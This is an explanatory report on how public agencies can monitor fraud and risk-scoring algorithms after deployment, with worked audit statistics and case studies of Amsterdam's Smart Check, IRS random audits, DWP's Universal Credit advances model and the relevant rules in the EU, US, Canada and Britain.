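### Why recorded outcomes mislead

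Because of selective labels, the records leave out errors in cases that nobody reviewed. Late outcomes cause a second distortion. If an employment service checks in March who found work after January's recommendations, people who are about to start a job will count as failures.

A third distortion arises when an agency's help prevents the outcome its tool predicted. Suppose a city's tool flags 1,000 households a year as likely to face eviction, and 400 of them would be evicted without help. The city gives all 1,000 rent support, which prevents half of those evictions. The records then show 200 evictions, so the tool's warnings appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If the recorded rate falls to 15% the next year, the city can't tell whether the tool has become less accurate or the support more effective.

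*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in hospitals that predict which patients will have to return within 30 days. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments mostly for patients with high predicted risk, the tool's high-risk predictions look less reliable than they are, and its low-risk predictions look more reliable.

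### Checking cases the tool did not flag

A random audit sample is a set of cases that an agency picks by chance, whatever the tool recommended, and checks in full. Suppose a benefit tool leaves 90,000 of 100,000 claims unflagged. The agency draws 300 of these at random, and its reviewers find no errors. If a share *p* of the unflagged claims were wrong, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

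That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the unflagged claims, or 900, are wrong. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

A limit of 900 wrong claims is still high. The tool in the first worked example missed 800 wrong claims among 87,200 unflagged ones, a fifth of all the wrong claims. A sample of 300 from those unflagged claims would contain no errors about 6% of the time, so a clean sample barely rules out a tool that bad. To bring the limit down to 90, the agency would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors. If reviewers do find errors, the estimate is still rough. Three errors in 300 suggest that 900 unflagged claims are wrong, but the true number could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,600.

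Reviewers who know that the tool passed a claim may look at it less carefully. The agency can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged files and hiding the tool's result. It should also have two people check some of the files separately, because reviewers make mistakes too.

A random audit works best for facts that already exist, because a reviewer can find out today whether a claimant reported the right income, but not whether a jobseeker will find work by next spring.

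### Checking flagged cases

A sample of flagged cases shows how often the tool recommends action wrongly. Suppose 10% of a tool's recommendations to act are normally wrong, and the agency wants to know if that share rises. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If *p*₀ is the normal rate and *p*₁ the higher one, the number of cases it has to check is

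*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

| Share of wrong recommendations rises from 10% to | Cases to check | Time at 50 checks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,470 | 29 weeks |
| 15% | 250 | 5 weeks |
| 20% | 70 | Under 2 weeks |

A small office is therefore unlikely to detect a small deterioration quickly this way. If the outcome takes six months to appear, the 29 weeks become more than a year. A cumulative-sum chart of the weekly results would let the agency react to a large fault before it has collected the full sample.

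The calculation also assumes the agency knows the normal rate exactly. If the agency estimated the 10% from an earlier sample, it needs about 3,000 checks from before the change and 3,000 from after it to detect a rise to 12%.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* distinguishes two tests an agency can run on such samples. The first compares the tool's current performance with its performance before launch, and the second compares it with a fixed minimum. Only the second can expose a tool that was bad from the start, but a very good tool could get much worse before failing it. An agency can run both tests on the same checked cases.

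### How to divide the checks

An agency that can afford 1,000 checks has to decide how many to spend on flagged claims and how many on unflagged ones. Suppose that 2,500 of 10,000 flagged claims and 900 of 90,000 unflagged claims are wrong, 3,400 in all. This is how closely the agency could estimate that total:

| Flagged claims checked | Unflagged claims checked | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
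| 900 | 100 | ±1,780 |
| 500 | 500 | ±870 |
| 330 | 670 | ±820 |
| 100 | 900 | ±1,030 |

The best split is about one to two, but an even split is almost as good. The worst split in the table puts nearly all the checks on flagged claims, as an agency would if it only wanted to catch errors. Agencies that already review every flagged claim can use most of their extra checks on unflagged ones.

Henderson and colleagues point out in *Beyond Ads* that an agency can adjust the amount of random checking as it learns. It could check many cases at random when a tool is new and fewer once the error rate has been steady for a year or two.

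An agency needs to check small groups separately. If a minority's claims make up 2% of the unflagged claims, a random sample of 300 will include only about six of them. Finding no errors in those six is compatible with an error rate of up to 39%, so the agency learns almost nothing about that group from the sample.

The agency could check 300 of the minority's 1,800 unflagged claims and 300 of everyone else's. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each minority claim as six claims and each of the others as 294. But members of the minority would be 49 times as likely as other people to face a random check, which is hard to defend if the purpose is to find out whether the tool treats them unfairly. Unless there are signs of a serious fault, it seems better to pool several years of ordinary random checks or to start with checks that don't involve the claimant.

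### Tax audits that collect money and measure errors

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long audited a random sample of tax returns, separately from its audits of suspicious ones. It checks about 15,000 of these randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also uses the random audits, rather than the targeted ones, to train a model that predicts which returns are likely to need a large correction, so that the model doesn't learn only about people the IRS already suspected. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the IRS has been doing fewer of them.

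Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population in which the audit result for every return was already known. In each simulated year, a selection method picked 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received their audit results a year later. It also had to estimate the average under-reported tax across the population.

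One method sorts tax returns into groups by predicted under-reporting, then selects returns for audit at random, with a higher chance of selection in groups with higher predictions. Because the agency knows each return's chance of selection, it can correct for the differences by counting a selected return that had a 1 in 100 chance as 100 returns, for example.

| How the method picks returns | Under-reported tax found | Systematic error in the estimate | Random spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
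|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted lottery | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The lottery found more than three times as much tax as random selection and 7% less than always picking the highest predictions. It also almost eliminated the systematic error. But its estimates varied so much that any one of them could easily be further off than an estimate from the biased methods. Henderson and colleagues still prefer it for public agencies because random errors average out over the years, whereas a systematic error persists and the agency doesn't know how large it is.

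The third row may be the more useful result for an agency with few auditors. Adding some random selections cut the systematic error by more than half and cost about 5% of the revenue. The lottery's estimates vary widely partly because the simulation included few audits. With 15,000 audits a year, their spread would be about a fifth as large.

More profitable methods also selected people with higher incomes and led to fewer pointless audits. These results come from old records, though, and the random audits may have missed evasion by the rich. The researchers wrote that the IRS was using the results in its work on audit selection.

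### Handling some cases without the tool

An audit can't show what would have happened to a household if the city hadn't helped it. To find out, the city has to withhold rent support from some flagged households, chosen at random. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 flagged households get support and 100 of them are evicted, compared with 200 of the other 500. The tool's warnings are therefore right 40% of the time, and support halves the risk of eviction. If evictions among supported households fall from 20% to 15% the next year, the city can use the unsupported group to find out why. The tool has become less accurate if 30% of that group are evicted, whereas the support has improved if the rate is still 40%.

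A city could also pause the support for everyone. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that a pause leaves the staff who provide the help without work, while a randomised trial keeps them as busy as before. They also offer a way to use data from people who got help, by weighting them so that their outcomes as a group resemble what would have happened without it. In tests on synthetic and real data, this method identified the better of two models more often than using the untreated group alone. It requires good estimates of how people would have fared without help, which a small agency may not have.

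An agency can instead withhold only the recommendation and let officials decide as they did before, as the child-protection trials in Colorado did with risk scores. This tests whether the tool improves decisions, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the predictions, because officials who can't see the score will still help many of the people at risk, which can change their outcomes. If the agency keeps handling a random 5% of cases without the tool after launch, it can detect when the tool stops helping. UWV's experiment with overpayment warnings, described by Dees and colleagues, shows why this comparison matters. The predictions were fairly good, but the overpayments continued.

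Withholding a recommendation is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps and the people without it get the usual service. Withholding the help itself is defensible when there are too few places, since some people have to go without and a lottery is at least fair. It is much harder to justify when help is available and the possible harm is grave. Spain's police, for example, could not ethically leave women with high risk ratings unprotected to find out how many would be attacked. In such work, an agency can limit the experiment to borderline cases or vary something less important, such as whether officials see the score before or after discussing the case. It should also decide in advance what result would end the experiment.

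Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing whether predictions change outcomes before anyone builds a model. Researchers assign predictions at random and see whether the outcomes differ. If *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them, the minimum number of people in each group is about

3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²).

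If one prediction leads to a bad outcome in 20% of cases and the other in 15%, the test needs about 440 people per group. For a difference between 20% and 19%, it needs about 12,000. At these sizes, the test detects the effect only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many people. Many offices could therefore never detect a small effect, however carefully they ran the test.

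The method also assumes that a prediction affects everyone equally. If a warning helps some families and harms others, the effects may cancel out in the average. Giving a caseworker a random label for a real family is worse than giving no label, because it could send investigators to the wrong home. An agency could instead learn much of what it needs by randomising whether officials see the true score.

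### Monitoring without an experiment

When an agency can't run an experiment, it can compare predicted risks with actual outcomes only among people who didn't get help, because the help can't have altered their outcomes. These people usually have lower risks than the rest, but Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the comparison can still work among people with the same predicted risk. For example, among households that got no help and had a predicted eviction risk of 30%, about 30% should face eviction. If the figure rises to 45%, the tool may have become less accurate.

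This method is valid if, among people with the same score, the decision to help does not depend on who would have done badly without help. Often it does, because good caseworkers help families whose situation looks worse than their score suggests. The method can still detect a change if caseworkers keep choosing whom to help in the same way. It may fail if they start to distrust the tool and rely more on their own judgment, which could easily happen just as the tool gets worse.

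Too much trust in a tool can delay the detection of its faults. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. When a fault mainly affected high-risk patients, detection took much longer than with doctors who ignored the tool, because hardly any high-risk patients remained untreated. For such cases, the researchers suggest educating users about over-reliance or, where ethical, randomly withholding some recommendations.

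The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues compared six ways of monitoring the hospital readmission tool. In their simulations, a method that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Its speed was partly accidental, because the warnings began to look less accurate as soon as doctors acted on them. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the most sensitive tested for any group of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. This method can raise an alarm about a small, long-standing inaccuracy, so someone has to investigate the cause of an alarm.

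Randomising treatment sped up detection when the fault concerned a treatment that doctors rarely chose, because more patients then received it, but slowed detection when the fault concerned the usual treatment. An agency should therefore simulate the faults it worries about before it runs an experiment.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam unusually thoroughly tested Smart Check, a tool that recommended welfare applications for investigation, and still couldn't settle whether it was fair. The city began designing the tool in 2019 because it wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

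The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the label was partly subjective.

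The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model's results differed by nationality:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

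The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose to equalise the figure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants.

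To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. It gave more weight to non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong and less to those whose applications had real problems, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than the city had hoped, and its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers'. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal.

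The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The city would have needed around 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, to detect such a gap reliably.

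The pilot also lacked a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says that a person reviewed the same applications. That review would have helped as a comparison only if the person hadn't seen the model's result. Sending a random half of the applications through the old screening would have avoided the problem.

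The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, roughly the minimum needed for a clear answer at the pilot's pace. But in November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and the city council later agreed. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city had found to be biased in its own tests. Stopping the pilot was reasonable while real applicants bore the risk, but the city could have kept testing on closed cases, as it had before the pilot.

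### What random checks cost the people checked

If a full check takes three hours, a sample of 300 takes 900 hours, or a little over half a year's work for one employee. The 1,470 checks needed to detect a rise from 10% to 12% take nearly three years' work. A tool that saves less staff time than the checks take may not be worth monitoring so closely, and in that case it is doubtful whether the agency should use it for serious decisions.

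The burden on claimants matters more. Most people in a random sample have done nothing wrong. Amsterdam's investigators can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and a check can delay a payment that someone needs for food. But in the example with 10,000 flags, 7,500 people with correct claims already face a review because of the tool, and a random sample of 300 adds only about 4% to that number.

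Agencies can make random checks much gentler than fraud investigations. Reviewers can start with existing records and contact the claimant only if the records leave a question open. The agency can keep paying during the check and give people time to correct honest mistakes. Amsterdam's repeat checks before the pilot had no consequences at all for the people checked. But a check that uses only existing records will miss errors that don't show up in them, so the agency still needs to contact some people.

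Testing for bias can conflict with privacy. An agency can't measure how often it wrongly flags people of a certain nationality unless it knows their nationality, and Dutch families have good reason to fear what officials might do with that information. When journalists wanted to test Amsterdam's Smart Check, the city ran their tests on its own data and released only totals for each group. This was only a partial solution, because outsiders had to trust the city's figures and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

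Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, opposed the whole project. It argued in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. Random checks require far less data about each person than a model that scores every applicant, though they don't resolve the council's objection. Each check also creates a new record, which should state that the claim was selected at random, so that no other office later mistakes the check for a sign of suspected fraud.

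## What monitoring do laws require, and what do agencies publish?

Amsterdam's thorough testing of Smart Check was largely voluntary. The European Union, the United States, Canada and Britain have, or will soon have, rules for tools already in use, but none of these rules requires a random audit sample or sets a maximum error rate. They mostly direct agencies to monitor or describe their tools and let each agency choose how.

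### The EU's AI Act

As written, the EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the four, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Annex III covers tools that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits, along with many tools in policing, migration and employment.

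The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a tool, and the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds its own tool is both. A provider must design the tool so that officials can understand its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. Before first using a high-risk tool, a public body must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover whom the tool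 could harm and what the body would do about it.

These duties would help with some of the failures described earlier, but less than they seem to. Deployers must keep a tool's logs for at least six months. An agency that kept only the minimum could not trace a fault as old as Allegheny County's, which lasted two and a half years. Providers must normally report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights law, within 15 days. That period starts when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so the rule does not help agencies find faults that nobody has noticed.

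National authorities will enforce the Act. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or more, but each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. In the meantime, the main constraint on agencies is data protection law, which was the basis for the Dutch fine over the list of suspected fraudsters.

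### The United States, Canada and Britain

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, sent federal agencies a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies had a year to introduce pre-launch tests, impact assessments, continuing monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply, but its own chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons and reporting the waiver to OMB.

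Canada's directive on automated decisions covers federal software that assists or replaces an official's judgment. A department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the tool one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. The department must test the tool for bias before launch and monitor its outcomes on a schedule afterwards. The questionnaire includes a question about whether the department will log cases where officials override the tool, the kind of record that exposed many faulty hospital alerts.

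Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that departments use to describe their tools to the public. They have to explain how they maintain a tool, but the standard doesn't require them to run any particular check. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 published records, all but nine released since the start of 2025. Government guidance makes the records mandatory, but no law does. Departments also have duties under equality and data protection law, whether or not they publish a record.

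| | Does it cover rules-based tools? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not if people wrote all the rules | National authorities | Orders and possibly fines |
| US memorandum | Not if people wrote all the rules | The agency, which reports to OMB | The agency must stop using the tool |
| Canadian directive | Yes | The department, under Treasury Board oversight | Internal corrective measures |
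| British records | Yes, if the tool is complex enough | Mostly the department itself | No legal penalty |

The first column matters because several tools in the earlier cases did not learn from data. ICE's detention tool added up points under written scoring rules, so the American memorandum would probably not apply to it, even though ICE changed those rules in ways that affected thousands of people. The Dutch welfare engine Avola may fall outside the AI Act for the same reason. The Act's boundary isn't settled, because it covers some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded.

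### Britain's model for benefit advances

The rules let some agencies decide most of what they publish. One example is DWP, Britain's benefits department. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to pay their bills until their first regular payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months. DWP responded with several controls, including a machine learning model it began using in 2021.

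The model scores each request before payment and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses the advance. DWP also mixes in other requests as a control group. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee doesn't see a score and isn't told that the model picked the case. This is a good defence against automation bias, because the employee has no recommendation to follow. But employees who don't know the model referred a case can't report that it keeps making the same mistake, as doctors in Boston did about their alerts.

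MPs had been asking for years how the model treats different groups. In an undated answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, the government refused to publish the results of its trials because fraudsters could use them. In 2023 DWP's most senior official wrote to MPs about their recommendation on protected groups and vulnerable claimants (Schofield (2023), in *TM26*). Neil Couling, the director general responsible for fraud, promised that analysts outside the team running the system would oversee the analysis (The Stack, *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*). DWP privately shared an early analysis with some MPs and published its first full one in July 2025.

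The savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield's (2025) letter to the committee's chair, puts them at less than £5 million over three years from about 7,000 refused requests, or at most about £700 per refusal. Trendall reports that DWP did not answer when journalists asked whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool. Schofield attributes a much larger reduction in fraud to the controls as a whole. He estimates advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021/22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024/25, but these ranges overlap too much to show how far it fell.

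### Which errors the department measures

The July 2025 analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred different groups to an employee, and how often those referrals were right. DWP published only ratios between groups, not the rates themselves. To estimate how many genuine claimants the model sent for checks, one has to assume a rate for the comparison group. If *r* is the ratio of referrals, *c* the ratio of right referrals and *p* the share of the comparison group's referrals that are right, the ratio of wrong referrals per request is

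*r*(1 − *cp*) / (1 − *p*).

The last column assumes that *p* is 20%, which is an invented figure.

| Group, and whom DWP compared it with | Referrals | Share of referrals that were right | Wrong referrals per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 45–54, with 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65, with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
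| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| People reporting an illness, with others | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

Whatever the value of *p*, non-UK nationals faced at least 2.27 times as many wrong referrals per request as UK nationals, and people aged 55 to 65 faced at least 2.8 times as many as those aged 35 to 44. For claimants aged 66 or over, the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups and promised to retrain it, but judged it still reasonable to use.

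DWP's test for a good result is weak, because it requires only that the two ratios move in the same direction. Couples counted as a success because the model referred them less often than single people and its referrals of them were correct less often. But it referred couples only 17% less often, while those referrals were correct only a quarter as often. Couples may therefore have been wrongly referred about as often as single people.

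The analysis also counts a referral as right if the employee refused the advance. If an honest claimant couldn't produce a document in time and the employee refused, DWP's figures would count that person as a detected fraudster. An employee may also approve a fraudulent request, which would make a sound referral look wrong. Nobody can tell how common either mistake is without rechecking some of the decisions.

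DWP's main claim for the model is that it is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraud. This figure alone doesn't show how many flags are right or how much fraud the model misses. About 6% of flagged requests would be fraudulent if 2% of all requests were, and 29% would be if 10% of all requests were. The model would find about 3% of the fraud if it flagged 1% of requests, and 29% if it flagged 10%. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use, so outsiders can't calculate how much fraud it misses.

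DWP also describes the random sample confusingly, saying that it combined random low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk and nobody adjusted for that, the model could look at most twice as good as the sample, even if it caught every fraud. So either the 2.9 reflects an adjustment, or "equal proportions" means that DWP sampled the same fraction of each group.

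The analysis also doesn't report how much fraud was found among the low-risk requests, which is the fraud the model missed. Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal random programme to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent. The sample may be too small to measure this, or the checks may be too light.

DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. For others, such as race, sex and disability, it relies on an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70% of the claimants the model flagged gave usable answers. Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, argues that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could ask a sample of claimants directly, though people under suspicion may not want to answer.

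### The department's explanation

At a hearing in December 2025, Couling argued that equal treatment is the wrong test for a fraud model because "the fraudsters hide among the people with protected characteristics" (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). Someone who falsely claims to be disabled gets more money, so a model that finds such people will refer more claimants recorded as disabled.

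He is right that unequal referral rates don't prove a model unfair. But his argument is a reason to count how many genuine claimants in each group the model refers, and DWP hasn't published that. His example also fits the advances model badly, because the model referred people who reported an illness only about a third as often as others. (Reporting an illness isn't the same as having a disability in law.)

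Couling attributed the high referral rate for older people to couples in which one partner is a pensioner. Pensioners can't normally claim Universal Credit, but they can be part of a couple's claim, and the model had not learned this exception. When an MP objected that the problem began at age 45, Couling replied that pensioners often have younger partners. This may partly explain the rate, but DWP would have to publish figures for couples and single people in each age group to confirm it.

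He also said he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment" because commentators had misunderstood it. DWP sent the committee the first assessment under the new name on 10 July 2026, with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), and the committee published it on 3 September. Trendall had reported in April that the assessment was expected to give details of the retraining. A narrower gap in referrals would not be enough to show that the retraining worked, because the model could refer fewer older people simply by referring fewer people of every age, and still be wrong about most of those it picked.

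### Choosing claims for review

The advances model is small compared with DWP's next possible use of machine learning. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), from 19 November, reports that the department is testing a model to choose existing claims for review, and that staff will make all the decisions. In October, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That can be true of both models, since an employee looks at the case first, but the reply gave no figures for either.

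DWP already runs these reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews. It uses automated data matching to pick cases, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review* by CPAG, a British anti-poverty charity. Officials told the Public Accounts Committee that about 6,000 people work on the reviews and had looked at 900,000 cases in the past year. Couling said about 28% of reviews now find an error. At that rate, about 650,000 of the 900,000 reviews would be of correct claims.

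He also seemed to say that 24% of all claims contain an error, including trivial ones. If so, the present selection finds errors only slightly more often than random selection would, though he explained that it is meant to find the expensive ones. A model could well do better. DWP is also much better placed to test it than it was with advances, because it already checks a large random sample of benefit claims every year and could compare the claims the model selects with that sample.

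### Would publication help fraudsters?

DWP left 17 fields of its transparency record blank, using an exemption in freedom of information law for material that could hamper the prevention of crime. The concern is reasonable for some of the fields. If a gang knew that a new bank account raised the score, it would use an old one. Even the number of requests the model flags could help a gang estimate its chances of being checked.

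It is much harder to see how a fraudster would use the number of records in the training data, or the fact that referrals of couples are usually wrong. Error rates measure how well the model works without revealing what it looks for. Couling told the committee that DWP was "very happy to share" the model's outputs. According to the record, DWP retrains the model after a "significant" fall in performance, but the record does not give a threshold. A published threshold would let MPs know when the department had missed it.

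Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". She points out that they apply the exemptions from freedom of information law to their transparency records, but nobody can appeal against a field left blank. People can formally request the same information and appeal if the department refuses, but that takes time and may fail, as it did for Privacy International when the information regulator accepted the Home Office's account of IPIC.

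Confidential access is a possible compromise, and DWP has tried it. The IMA, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into whether the advances model discriminates by nationality. The IMA reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it visited the department, saw classified information and was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. It closed the matter in August without further action.

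A model can refer foreign nationals more often without using nationality, for instance if it relies on how recently someone first appeared in British records. DWP's own analysis found that the model referred them more than twice as often. EU citizens are only some of the foreign nationals, so the IMA may have good grounds for its conclusion, but it doesn't explain in its public summary how it reconciled that conclusion with DWP's finding.

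### What Dutch auditors found

National auditors can also examine confidential material and publish their conclusions. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using, from simple rules to complex models. It checked each against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy, security and ethics, and six of the nine failed.

Auditors found that the police had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would occur. The office responsible for identity documents used a supplier's software to judge passport photos and couldn't verify for itself whether the software worked properly. The auditors named these tools and their faults without revealing which streets the police would watch. They also examined simple algorithms, some of which the AI Act may not cover.

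The auditors didn't choose the nine tools at random, so the six failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the Dutch government. They also mainly examined whether each organisation had its tool under control, rather than how many people got a wrong result. DWP's advances model might do fairly well in such an audit, since DWP has a control group, a human decision and a regular assessment. An auditor would also have to reopen a sample of the files to find out how many honest claimants the model sends for checks, or how many lose an advance they should have had.
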